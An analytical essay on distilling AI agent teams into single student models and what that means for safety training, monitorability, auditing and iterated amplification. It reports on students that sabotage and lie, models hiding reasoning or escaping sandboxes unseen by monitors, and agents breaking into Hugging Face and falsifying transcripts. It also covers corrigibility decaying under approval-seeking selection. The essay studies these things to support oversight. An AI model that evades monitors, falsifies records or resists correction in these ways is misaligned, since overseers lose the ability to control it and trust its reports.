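Immediately after distillation, the two distilled students looked equally safe. The on-policy student's advantage appeared only after both had learned something unrelated, and by then the offline student was no safer than one with ordinary safety training. On-policy distillation from a teacher without safety pretraining did no better, ending at 15.82%, so both the teacher and the method mattered. The on-policy student also scored 48.2% on general ability tests, far above its teacher's 27.4%.

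Shang and colleagues attribute the gap to the usual advantage of on-policy training, which is that the teacher can correct harmful answers the student has begun. This is plausible, and the on-policy student did assign much lower probabilities to harmful words. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on the student's own text, because the two versions also used different loss functions. The offline version used the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the on-policy version used the reverse.

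The advantage was smaller when the students were larger Llama models, with the on-policy student ending at about 12% and the ordinary one at 17–19%. It disappeared when a fifth or more of the later training data was harmful.

### From a written rule to a habit

In *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), teacher and student begin as the same model, but only the teacher reads a written safety policy. A strong model first invents requests that would break the policy. For each request x, Wu and colleagues then compute

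s(x) = ℓ(student's answer) − ℓ(teacher's answer)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student gives to an answer. A high score means that the student finds the policy-guided answer unlikely, so there is something to learn. The highest-scoring requests then serve for on-policy distillation, in which the student never sees the policy.

On four sets of harmful requests and attacks, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time on average. Putting the policy in its context reduced this to 19.3%, and training with *PolicyAlign* reduced it to 7.0% with no policy in the context. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers reduced it to 8.0% but damaged other abilities. The model's score on a mathematics test fell from 53.4% to 40.4%, whereas with *PolicyAlign* it rose slightly to 54.2%. The *PolicyAlign* student also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The comparison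 does not isolate the effect of on-policy versus offline training, because the safe answers came from another model.

In the notation (M, R, H), this method turns a written rule in R into a habit in M′. A maintenance teacher could read the rule "ask before changing customer data" and train a student to ask even when the student isn't given the rule. That could preserve a safeguard that appears too rarely in the team's logs for a student to learn it from them. So far Wu and colleagues have tested the method only on single text replies, where the model has no tool results to read and no half-finished job to protect.

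Deliberative alignment is an offline version of the idea. A teacher reads the policy and writes out its reasoning and a safe answer, and the student imitates both without seeing the policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) compared seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students were not reliably safer, which the paper calls an alignment gap.

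Much of the students' unsafe behaviour seems to have come from their own base models. When a student gave an unsafe answer, its token probabilities were closer to those of its base model than when it gave a safe one. Even when a single attempt at a request was unsafe, most of eight attempts were often safe. Choosing the attempt whose internal representation least resembled the base model's reduced successful attacks by 28–35%, but also somewhat reduced general ability. Distillation had apparently added a new habit without removing the base model's unsafe one. Training on a safe team's trajectories is therefore not enough to make a student safe if its base model was unsafe.

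### What this means for training on a team's logs

Trajectory training is usually offline, so the results of Shang and colleagues are a reason for concern. A maintenance student could copy the team's caution, pass a safety test, and then lose that caution when the developer next trains it on the company's new code. But the students in that study answered chat requests, and nobody has repeated the comparison with long runs of tool use. Also, the repair published by Guo and colleagues trains the student on a fixed set of examples, despite the method's name. Their results suggest that fixed examples can be enough to restore refusals if the student learns from a safe teacher's probabilities and not just its words.

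On-policy training is not inherently safer. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) distilled students from a teacher deliberately trained to give harmful advice, using only harmless prompts. The harmful tendency transferred more strongly through on-policy distillation than through ordinary imitation, even though the on-policy students never trained on text the teacher had written. The teacher determined which kinds of task the tendency spread to, while its strength in the student depended on the training data.

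A developer could therefore train the student to imitate the team's logs for skill, then run a shorter on-policy stage in which the teacher is a single trusted model given the team's safety rules. That model provides one set of next-token probabilities for the student to match, which a team doesn't have. But the student's caution would then depend heavily on one model, and any bad habits that model has could easily pass to the student.

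### Distilling a bad habit away

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes using distillation to remove unwanted traits. For example, reinforcement learning might produce a very capable model that often cheated to earn its rewards and may now be working against its developers. The developers could then take a weaker model that is probably not scheming, such as the same model before reinforcement learning, and train it on carefully chosen runs of the stronger one.

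Distillation might pass on the teacher's skills without its cheating, because the developer can choose the data. The original training may have taught both together. The developer can then have the teacher produce runs on tasks where it doesn't cheat, filter out the remaining bad ones, and train the student on the rest. Distilling what a model learned in reinforcement learning takes far less compute than the original training, so the developer can try several times. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising.

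It also lists ways the proposal could fail. Some bad runs may be too subtle to catch, especially if the stronger model plants them on purpose. Even clean runs may reveal enough about the model that produced them for the student to end up with the same internal structure. Or any capable model trained this way might develop the same fault, whatever the data.

The findings on subliminal learning make the second failure more likely, at least when the student starts from the teacher's base model, as in Redwood's central example. Cloud and colleagues found that hidden traits pass most readily in this setup. Askin and colleagues also cite a production training pipeline in which filtering out episodes of cheating did not remove the misbehaviour that followed from them. Rewording the data may not help either, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments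 in which traits survived faithful paraphrase.

A student from a different model family than the teacher should inherit less. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models than between copies of the same model. But Dixit's leaks still passed from Gemini to Llama. Changing families also rules out the version of the proposal that needs the least training, in which the student only has to relearn what reinforcement learning added. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA might also reduce transfer, if Nief and colleagues' result extends beyond favourite animals.

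Redwood Research suggests that developers pause partway through training and ask the student which runs contain sabotage, to find those that a filter missed. At the start of training, the student is too weak to recognise subtle sabotage in the data, and by the end it may have learned to sabotage work itself and lie about it. In between, there may be a period when it can recognise the sabotage and still answers honestly. Moving the most suspicious runs to the end of training could make that period longer. Redwood expects that the student's answers alone would not persuade a sceptical company to act, but a person could check the runs it identified.

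## What an overseer can still read in the student

A developer can't rely only on asking a student about sabotage, because its answers may be deceptive. Most oversight after deployment depends on reading what the student writes and does. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

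The messages between a team's agents are unusually good evidence for an overseer because each agent has its own context. A student that works in one context can write messages that look just like the team's but are much weaker evidence.

### Why a handoff has to be informative

Suppose the request to the maintenance team ends with a warning that nobody may change the payments module before Friday, because the finance department is closing the month's accounts. The orchestrator reads the request, but the coder sees only the orchestrator's assignment. If the coder leaves the payments module alone, an overseer can expect to find the reason in the assignment. If the assignment doesn't mention payments, the coder will probably change the module, and the overseer will be able to see in the log that the orchestrator left the warning out.

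Information theory makes this exact. Let C be the orchestrator's context, M its message, A the coder's next action, and K everything else the coder can see. I(X; Y | K) measures, in bits, how much X reveals about Y to someone who already knows K. If M is the only route from C to A, then

I(A; C | K) ≤ I(M; C | K)

The coder's action can depend on the orchestrator's context only through the message. If the message only picks one of two modules, the coder learns at most one bit from the orchestrator.

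The inequality applies only if the overseer reads every route between the agents, so on a software team, where agents also share files, the overseer has to read those as well as the messages. The inequality also concerns information, which a person may not be able to read. Two copies of a model could give a phrase a meaning that a human reader would miss, and some experimental agents don't exchange text. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studies agents that communicate through their internal states.

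A student does all of this in one context. It reads the warning, writes an assignment under the orchestrator's label, and then does the work under the coder's label. Because it can look back at the request when it reaches the payments module, it might do the right thing even if the assignment omits the warning or names the wrong module. This is an advantage, since a warning can't get lost between agents. But an overseer can no longer tell from the assignment what the student acted on.

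Imitation may train the student to rely on either the request or the assignment, because the two agree in nearly every team log and following either one gives nearly the same loss. Reinforcement learning could further weaken the link between the assignment and the student's work. In a team, a bad assignment makes the coder fail, which lowers the reward. A student working in one context can write a useless assignment and still finish the job by following the request, so rewarding finished work doesn't train it to keep its assignments complete.

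### Editing the handoff

An overseer can test whether the assignment matters by changing it. The overseer stops a run just after the student has written the assignment, replaces "payments" with "invoices" as the module to leave alone, and lets the student continue. Repeating this many times with both versions gives a simple measure:

F = P(leaves invoices alone | edited) − P(leaves invoices alone | original)

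Suppose the team's coder leaves the invoices module alone in 96 of 100 runs with the edited assignment and in 1 of 100 with the original. Then F is 0.95. If a student leaves the module alone in 31 of 100 runs with the edited assignment and in 1 of 100 with the original, its F is 0.30, and an overseer should not rely on its assignments to predict what it will do.

The edit has to be the only change. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) sets out the conditions for a similar test on agents that exchange internal states. The experimenter replaces one message and keeps the receiver's context, weights, prompt and method of generating output fixed. The replacements include messages of about the same length from other examples, which helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any message.

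*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) uses this kind of test to study safety violations. It restarts team runs from 959 frozen points under five conditions. The receiving agent gets the original message, no message, neutral text of the same word count, the message under another sender's label, or the message only after it has committed to its current action. The late message is a useful control because it can't have caused a decision the agent had already made. Changing the sender's label would be a good test for a student that plays several roles. If an objection has the same effect under the coder's label as under the reviewer's, the reviewer's role adds little.

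A low F is not always bad, because the edited assignment contradicts the request, and a student that follows the request is protecting the right module. The overseer should check whether the student writes that the two disagree. A high F isn't conclusive, because the action may also depend on something the assignment leaves out. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from its reasons for the answer, and a monitor may be able to detect one without the other.

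In a second edit, the overseer leaves the assignment as it is and changes the request, for instance by adding that the sender would love to have everything finished by lunchtime. A coder with its own context can't react to this change because it never sees the request. If the student skips the slow tests after the edit and its assignment doesn't mention hurrying, the assignment omits part of the reason they were skipped.

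### What separate contexts add

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made versions of both edits in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. The model reasoned freely, wrote subquestions and answers in one context, or answered each subquestion in a separate context. To test whether the final answer depended on the written reasoning, the researchers planted errors in the reasoning or cut it short. They also added misleading cues to the question, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer.

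| Measure | Free reasoning, one context | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answer changed after planted errors | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading cues, in percentage points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

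Writing out subquestions in a single context produced 19 of the 24 points of improvement on planted errors. On misleading cues, however, the model that did this performed worse than the one that reasoned freely. Only answering the subquestions in separate contexts made the model much harder to mislead, because a model answering a subquestion usually couldn't see the cue. Separate contexts also lowered accuracy by about four points.

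A student that writes out a team's handoffs in one context is most like the setup in the middle column. Its handoffs may well affect what it does next, but so may other parts of the context that the handoffs don't mention. This evidence is indirect because Radhakrishnan and colleagues used an old model, prompted it rather than distilling it from a team, and had it answer questions without tools. Even with separate contexts, the model could see the original question in the final step and ignore the subanswers.

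Later models have also omitted from their reasoning what influenced their answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average.

### How much the student writes

The students in *Chain-of-Agents* write the most complete record of a team's roles. The sections are labelled, so an overseer can quickly find and edit a reflection. Li and colleagues did not test whether editing a reflection changes what the student does.

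The students in *AgentArk* are meant to absorb the debate's criticism during training, but they write a shortened trace with no roles. An overseer can see the checks in a solution but not the objections that prompted them. If a check is missing, the overseer can't tell whether the student considered the problem and found nothing.

Shorter traces are probably harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitorability improves as models write longer chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers or acts. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that OpenAI also found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one and is easier to monitor, but needs more compute. Developers distill teams to save tokens, so they have a reason to choose the student that writes less.

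A student could also answer with little or no visible reasoning. The model X in Christiano's first amplification experiments did this because it learned only from questions and final answers. In 2023 and 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained small models to work without written steps. Their later method removed the steps from the training text a few at a time until the model produced the answer directly, which worked for tasks such as multiplying long numbers. Their aim at the time was speed, and the models needed special training to work this way.

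Neither *Chain-of-Agents* nor *AgentArk* produced a student that works this way. Such a student would still leave a record of its tool calls. But in OpenAI's evaluations, monitors that read only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought. If the maintenance student changed 40 files and wrote nothing else, an overseer could see every change without learning why the student made it.

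### Written reasoning in late 2026

Current models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's training affects models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. They also studied its effect on controllability, the ability to control what the chain of thought contains, for example by leaving out a topic when told to.

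Models got better at unwritten reasoning as their base models' perplexity fell (that is, as the base models predicted text more accurately). Some changes in architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. A developer who repeats the distillation next year with a better base model may therefore get a student that needs to write down less of its reasoning, even if the team's logs are the same.

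Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. A team's logs are model-generated data, and *Chain-of-Agents* and *AgentArk* also used reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues did not study students of agent teams, so such a student may not gain the same control. A model with more control also won't necessarily hide anything. In separate tests, models with more control were no more successful at getting past monitors. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

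AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of models before release. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models that AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

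Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. In simulated sandboxes with weak protection, recent models escaped more often without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

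This suggests that a monitor is more likely to catch the maintenance student in an elaborate workaround than in a single bad command. Deleting a log file, for example, takes one short command and hardly any reasoning.

More text doesn't always help the monitor. Exame describes a simulated security test by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked the runs of GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the runs with a violation when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not said how many runs this covers or why the monitor did worse. The two models also belong to the same family, so they may share blind spots. A plausible justification may have persuaded the monitor. If so, a student that writes a confident review of its own work could mislead a monitor in the same way, and the overseer should test the monitor with and without the student's reviews.

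### Reading the activations instead

A developer could also examine the student's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text, which can contain information that never appears in its output. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company's interpretability team now works more on monitoring activations, partly because reading a model's text may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Some of Anthropic's monitors already use activations, but the team doesn't consider this method reliable enough to be the main defence.

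In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. They train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The pair gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original, so the description has to contain useful information about the activation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported this reading.

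An overseer could apply the tool to the maintenance student when it writes "approved". The description might show whether the student had considered the customers' names at all. But the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful or readable descriptions, so the overseer would need to check any single description by other means. The developer would probably also have to retrain or at least retest the tool for each new student, because distillation changes the weights that produce the activations.

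Distillation can make this kind of monitoring easier by giving a developer access to activations. A developer who builds a team from models hosted by another company usually can't see those models' activations, but can see the activations of an open-weight student trained on the team's logs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for several popular open models. The developer would have to check that the other company's terms allow its outputs to be used for training.

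Overseers don't always use the tools they have. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the published investigations give no sign that anyone examined the activations of the main model involved, during the attack or afterwards. OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running on those agents.

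### The case for a single trace

The Hugging Face incident also shows how much work it can take to review a team's logs. Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Some agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. One student working in one context would have left a single transcript to read and protect.

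Ordinary teams also leave scattered records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that current tools often omit retries, approvals and handoffs between agents, or record them poorly. When a job passes through several companies' systems, each company may have only part of the record. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an approval screen that shows a person one agent's general plan but hides another agent's calls to a payment system. The paper's threats, including this one, were drafted with the help of generative AI and reviewed by an expert, so the danger is plausible but has not been measured.

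Nian and colleagues list five things an auditor must establish after an incident. The table applies their list to the maintenance team and to a student that works in one context.

| The auditor's question | Team | Student in one context |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The harness has to record every agent's actions in detail | The same, for one agent |
| In what context? | Someone has to join several records in the right order | One record is already in order, unless the harness shortened it during the run |
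| Did it comply with the rules? | The record has to include the person's approval | The same, and an approval that the student wrote doesn't count |
| Who was responsible? | The handoffs can show which agent made the mistake, if the harness kept them | There is only one agent, but it may be unclear which earlier text led it astray |
| Is the evidence trustworthy? | The agents must not be able to alter the log | The same |

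The student's clearest advantage is in the second row. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, rewrites it and then gets a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent was complying with the rule or working around it. A single trace shows the attempts in order, while a team's logs may have the blocked attempt in one agent's record and the approval in another's.

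The answers to the other questions depend mostly on what the harness records. Nian and colleagues prove that an auditor can't decide whether an agent followed a rule if the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, however many events the log holds. If the maintenance harness records each deployment but not who approved it, merging the agents won't reveal the approver.

Much of the fragmentation can also be repaired with little overhead. Nian and colleagues describe a software layer that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record that nobody can alter unnoticed. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond. The records identified the agent that made the call but not the full chain of agents that delegated the work, so the harness would have to add an identifier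 to each handoff.

Reconstructing a record that nobody kept is much harder. One method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words so an investigator can later work out which agent wrote what. In the main tests, it attributed 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. When the experimenters removed all the agents' identifiers, its agent-level attributions were right only 22–24% of the time.

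For a short job like the library update, a single trace may well be easier to audit, since a person can read all of it in one sitting. On a long job, the trace still contains everything the student read and wrote, but any part of it could have caused a given action. The auditor of a team has more records to join, but each agent's context rules out most possible causes. Better logging can join a team's records, but it can't show which of 30,000 earlier tokens made a student delete a file. To find that, the auditor has to edit the text and rerun the student, or look at the student's activations.

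## Repeating the cycle of amplification and distillation

After training one student, a developer can build a new team from copies of it, then train another student on that team's work. Christiano's scheme needs this repetition because one round gives the student at most the abilities of one team. Repetition also carries losses forward. For example, if the first student no longer asks before changing customer data, the copies of it on the second team won't ask either.

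### The argument by induction

The original case for safety works like a mathematical induction, which proves a statement for a first case and then shows that it passes from each case to the next. It has three premises:

1. A[0] is aligned, because it imitates a careful person doing work that the person understands.
2. If A[n] is aligned, so is Amplify(human, A[n]), the team made of the person and many copies of A[n].
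3. If that team is aligned, so is A[n+1], the model that learns to imitate it.

Together the premises imply that A[1] is aligned, therefore A[2] is too, and so on for any number of rounds. Nobody has to judge A[50] directly, which matters because people may be unable to understand its work. But if a premise fails in any round, the argument does not show that alignment holds after that round.

In comments printed in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Christiano explains that the scheme aims for a model that tries to do what its user wants and never tries to do something catastrophic. This is a weaker claim than the word "aligned" suggests, because such a model could still cause a catastrophe by mistake. Christiano would address mistakes by making the model more competent, or by not using it where a failure would be catastrophic.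 The maintenance team would therefore still have a reason to keep a person at the deployment gate, even if the induction worked perfectly.

### Agreement on average and in the worst case

The third premise can mean two different things. Call an output bad if the teacher would have recognised it as catastrophic. Preservation on average means that bad outputs are rare in situations like those in the training data:

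P(A[n+1] gives a bad output) ≤ ε

The scheme probably needs preservation both on average and in the worst case. Worst-case preservation means that A[n+1] gives no bad output in any situation it could encounter, even if the training data contained nothing similar. Ordinary training lowers an average loss over recorded text, so at best it achieves preservation on average.

One reason is that the next team calls the model many times, and small risks add up, as they did for forbidden actions without a gate. If ε is 0.01% and failures are independent, a job that takes 1,000 calls has about a 9.5% chance of at least one bad output. Christiano proposes giving each subtask to several copies and following the majority. If three copies each fail 1% of the time, independently, the majority fails 0.03% of the time.

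Voting doesn't help when the same input makes every copy fail. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* gives the example of Kim, who almost never steals for fun but always does if a crush suggests it. If ten copies of Kim hear the suggestion, all ten will agree to steal. For inputs like this, Christiano proposes showing each copy only a small piece of the information, in the hope that only rare and complicated inputs can corrupt the model. A student that reads all the information in one context loses this protection.

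The other reason is that the situations change. According to *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, training a model to behave acceptably gives only an average guarantee, which no longer holds in situations unlike those in training. Iterated amplification creates such situations on purpose, because each new model takes on harder work than the last. A maintenance student trained on library updates might review a database migration in the next round, where its good record on library updates doesn't guarantee acceptable behavior.

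### Armstrong's objections

Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, argues that "preserving alignment" is not a well-defined idea. A system is aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] the courses of action open to it. A developer might manage to show that

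if A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then A[n+1] is aligned on T[n] using P[n].

But the scheme will use A[n+1] on T[n+1] with the options in P[n+1], and the statement doesn't cover those. A reader of Armstrong's gave a simple example. Suppose a system's only flaw is that each new version uses ten times as much energy as the last, starting from one watt. Nobody has any reason to object for several rounds, but after ten rounds the system uses ten gigawatts.

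Christiano answered that an aligned system must also judge its successor in a way that keeps the successor aligned, and that the successor must judge the next system in the same way. Armstrong accepted that this definition carries over from round to round. But it is hard to meet in the early rounds, because the person and A[0] have to assess models more capable than themselves. Armstrong suspected that any definition would fail to carry over, be too narrow to guarantee a good result, or already contain a full account of human values. The remaining possibility was that the induction would work but only one or two rounds would be needed. That would suit most of today's developers, who want a cheaper model rather than an endless series.

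Armstrong also doubts that a subagent can know whether its task is harmless. An agent that drives someone to a meeting has to know whether it may run over a pigeon on the way, and the answer changes if the pigeon is the last of its species. Giving every subagent the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. The same tension appeared when groups of agents chose badly because the decisive facts were scattered among them.

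Another objection is that in later rounds the overseer depends on the models for summaries and predictions, so the models that write the summaries can steer the overseer's decisions. A bias they all share is enough to do this, even if they don't conspire.

Selection can produce such a bias without anyone intending it. If the overseer asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good, the next model learns to produce plans that look good quickly. Suppose that 1% of plans rely on a misleading summary to win approval, that overseers accept those plans twice as often as honest ones, and that each student reproduces the mix of accepted plans. The odds of a misleading plan then double every round, so misleading plans make up 14% of the total after four rounds and 91% after ten. Looking for corrupted models creates a similar pressure, because it favours models that appear uncorrupted.

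Christiano's main reply is that the models need to be corrigible, which here means that they try to help the user and keep the user in control. They don't need to learn human values. Christiano expects corrigibility to be an easier and more forgiving target than human values, since a roughly corrigible model would help its user find and correct the remaining faults. If so, small errors would shrink from round to round. A commenter who set out this reply under Armstrong's post added that the advantage "may well be a mirage". Armstrong had tried several times to make a strong form of corrigibility work and failed each time. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* describes how corrigibility could decay. A model that seeks approval may get more of it by working faster and slightly less carefully, and each generation may go a little further.

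The selection objection seems the most serious for current agent teams. Christiano's reply requires something in each round to favour corrigible behaviour, and a developer who keeps only the runs with finished, working changes doesn't provide that. This filter removes the runs in which the coder stopped after a refusal, as in the example of the 1,000 maintenance runs.

### Securing the distillation step

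Armstrong had no real objection to distillation itself, which he called more an empirical question than a theoretical one. Christiano was more worried, and in 2018 he called the difficulty of ensuring good worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with known methods might be impossible. He suggested three ways to address it, all of which are more likely to work if the overseer is much more capable than the student. Amplification is supposed to provide such an overseer.

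In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the student fail, and the developer then trains the student on them. The team that taught the student could act as the adversary. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) applied this method to a classifier meant to filter out text in which someone is injured, with human adversaries using a tool to help them find failures. However, the search may never finish. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, the tenth takes 17 minutes and the thirtieth takes 34 years, but the student could still encounter the thirtieth on its first day of use.

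Verification would replace the search with a proof that no input leads to a bad output. This requires an exact definition of "bad", which nobody has for a task like maintaining software. Christiano proposed using a slow, trusted model of the teacher as the definition, and proving that the fast student never does anything the slow model would reject. But running the slow model takes a lot of compute, and a proof about every possible input might require running it very many times.

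Transparency means examining the student's internal workings. Christiano argued that training can make part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training. A student clever enough to betray its overseer must therefore use parts that are already active on the training data, where an overseer could look for them. But if the developer trains away every fault the overseer can see, the faults that remain after many rounds will be those the overseer can't see. Christiano therefore recommended treating the discovery of even one fault as a near miss and rethinking the project. Methods for reading activations have improved a great deal since then, but Anthropic still doesn't rely on them as its main defence.

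Even if one of these methods worked, the result might be too weak or too expensive for anyone to use. A developer limited to training models that people can trust has fewer options than a competitor without that limit. Christiano estimated that a safe system would have to be about 90% as efficient as the unsafe alternatives, and in 2017 he put the chance that the basic strategy could produce harmless agents as capable as the best at "perhaps as high as 50%". A sceptic in an online discussion gave a 5% chance that building the aligned version would take at most twice as long as building the unrestricted one, and only a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long.

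Recent practice gives the sceptic some support, since *Chain-of-Agents* and the most consistent method in *AgentArk* both went beyond imitation to reinforcement learning.

### Two cycles with one model

In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (October 2026), Lee, Xu and colleagues at Sakana AI and UC Berkeley ran the whole cycle twice with current agents. They present their method, MASS, as a way for a model to improve itself and do not claim that it preserves alignment. But it has the same structure as Christiano's scheme, and its distillation step uses only imitation.

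Amplification starts with a search for a good team of subagents. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes a workflow that gives each subagent a role and instructions, specifies what it must report back, and sets the order in which the orchestrator calls the subagents. Copies of the model carry out the task under this workflow. The model then compares the result with the best so far, keeps the workflow that produced the better result, and uses its own feedback to write the next workflow. One workflow kept for a finance task includes an auditor that checks whether the trading model has seen future data and can have faulty work sent back.

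Lee and colleagues ran the best workflow 18 times on each of eight research tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics. Additional instructions required the orchestrator to run every role as a real subagent and to check each report before building on it. The model ranked the finished work for each task by comparing it in pairs. The top 15 runs per task became training data, except for one that had ended early, which left 119 trajectories.

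Before training, the researchers deleted the workflow and the additional instructions from the orchestrator's text, so that it began with the task. The student learned to organise a team without being given instructions to do so, as the students in *PolicyAlign* learned to follow a policy they were never shown. As in *FaithEyes*, each agent's context became a separate training text, and the loss mask was 0 for all text that the agent had received but not written.

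The first student trained for about 19 hours on six GPUs, then served as solver, workflow writer and evaluator in the second cycle. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the finished work, and the models in the loop never received their verdicts.

| Measure | Original model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over the original model, three test tasks | – | 53.9% | 69.9% |
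| Runs with delegation to subagents, out of 110, given only the task | 1 | 48 | 87 |
| Runs in which one subagent revised another's code, out of 110 | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Evaluator's agreement with the outside judges | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis for science) | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench (machine-learning research, out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| DSBench (data modelling, 1 = best human) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
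| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The second cycle helped more than the first, and the second student won 60.8% of its direct comparisons with the first student. It also became a better evaluator without any training on evaluation. But the gains were narrow. In the first cycle they came from a single robotics task, while the student won slightly less than half the comparisons on the finance and pharmacy tests. The higher MLR-Bench score reflects more finished papers (50 out of 60, up from 31), which were no better on average. The two coding benchmarks, which are closest to the maintenance team's work, did not improve.

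The student also fell well short of the team that taught it. Across 11 tasks, the first student won 412 judgments against the original model and lost 248, but it won only 112 against the team's runs and lost 536. If we measure each lead by the logarithm of the odds, a common scale for pairwise contests, the share of the team's lead that the student kept is

ln(412/248) / [ln(412/248) + ln(536/112)] ≈ 0.51 / (0.51 + 1.57) ≈ 24%

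The comparison used the team's highest-ranked runs, so the true loss is probably smaller. Christiano's cycle makes progress as long as amplification adds more ability than distillation removes, and here it did. The same condition would be a poor standard for safety, because amplification may add no caution to replace what distillation removes.

### What MASS measured about safety

Lee and colleagues did not test whether the students refuse harmful requests, respect a prohibition or wait for approval. No person took part in the cycle, so there were no human intentions to preserve. The induction also requires a trusted starting model, and they did not examine whether the original Qwen model was one. A developer would have to test safety separately, since Hahm and colleagues found that even harmless agent training can reduce refusals. The teacher and student also shared a base model and were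 trained with LoRA, and hidden habits have passed between models under these conditions.

MASS also can't show whether a team's safeguards survive in a single context, because its student still calls subagents that work in their own contexts. The original model could already organise a team, and did so in all 110 runs when told to. Training led the second student to do so unprompted in 79% of runs on tasks like those in training, but no model did so in any of the 180 runs on MLR-Bench, another set of research tasks. A developer who relies on a separate reviewer should therefore have the harness start it.

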